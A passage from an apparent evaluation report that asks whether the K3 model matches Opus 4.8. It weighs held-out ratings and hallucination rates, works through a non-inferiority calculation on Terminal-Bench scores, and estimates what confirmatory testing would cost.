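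The best held-out evidence comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which described K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8 overall. On AA-Briefcase, its private test of long office tasks, K3 ranked second, behind Fable 5. In the model card's later figures, K3 leads Opus on this test by 194 rating points. If the ratings use the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about three-quarters of direct comparisons with Opus. Contamination of public benchmarks can't explain that lead, but the test covers only one kind of work. Artificial Analysis also found that K3's hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor, K2.6, so the claim of parity shouldn't extend to factual reliability without a separate test.

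Artificial Analysis tested K3 through Moonshot's own service before the weights were public. To confirm that the downloadable model performs equally well, someone has to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. A week on 64 GPUs would cost between about $21,500 and $86,000 at the rental rates used above. The cybersecurity tests by UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the most capable American models, so they don't show whether it matches Opus.

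The missing intervals matter even where K3 has a clear lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 scores 88.3 and Opus scores 84.6. If each model attempted the 89 tasks once, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.1 points by the unpaired formula. To show that K3 is less than 3 points worse than Opus, the test statistic would have to reach 1.645, but it would be only (3.7 + 3)/5.1, or about 1.3. Repeated attempts or task-by-task results could raise it above that threshold, but the two scores alone are not enough. The scores also come from different harnesses.

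On this evidence, K3 probably matched or beat Opus 4.8 on many coding and office tasks, but nobody had confirmed this with a margin chosen in advance. Running that test through the two companies' services would be fairly cheap. Artificial Analysis reports an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3 and $1.80 for Opus. At those prices, running 760 tasks on both models, once in a common harness and once in each model's own, would cost about $4,200. Long software tasks would cost more, but still far less than the $172,000 or more needed to repeat the necessary part of Rufus-Air's SFT.
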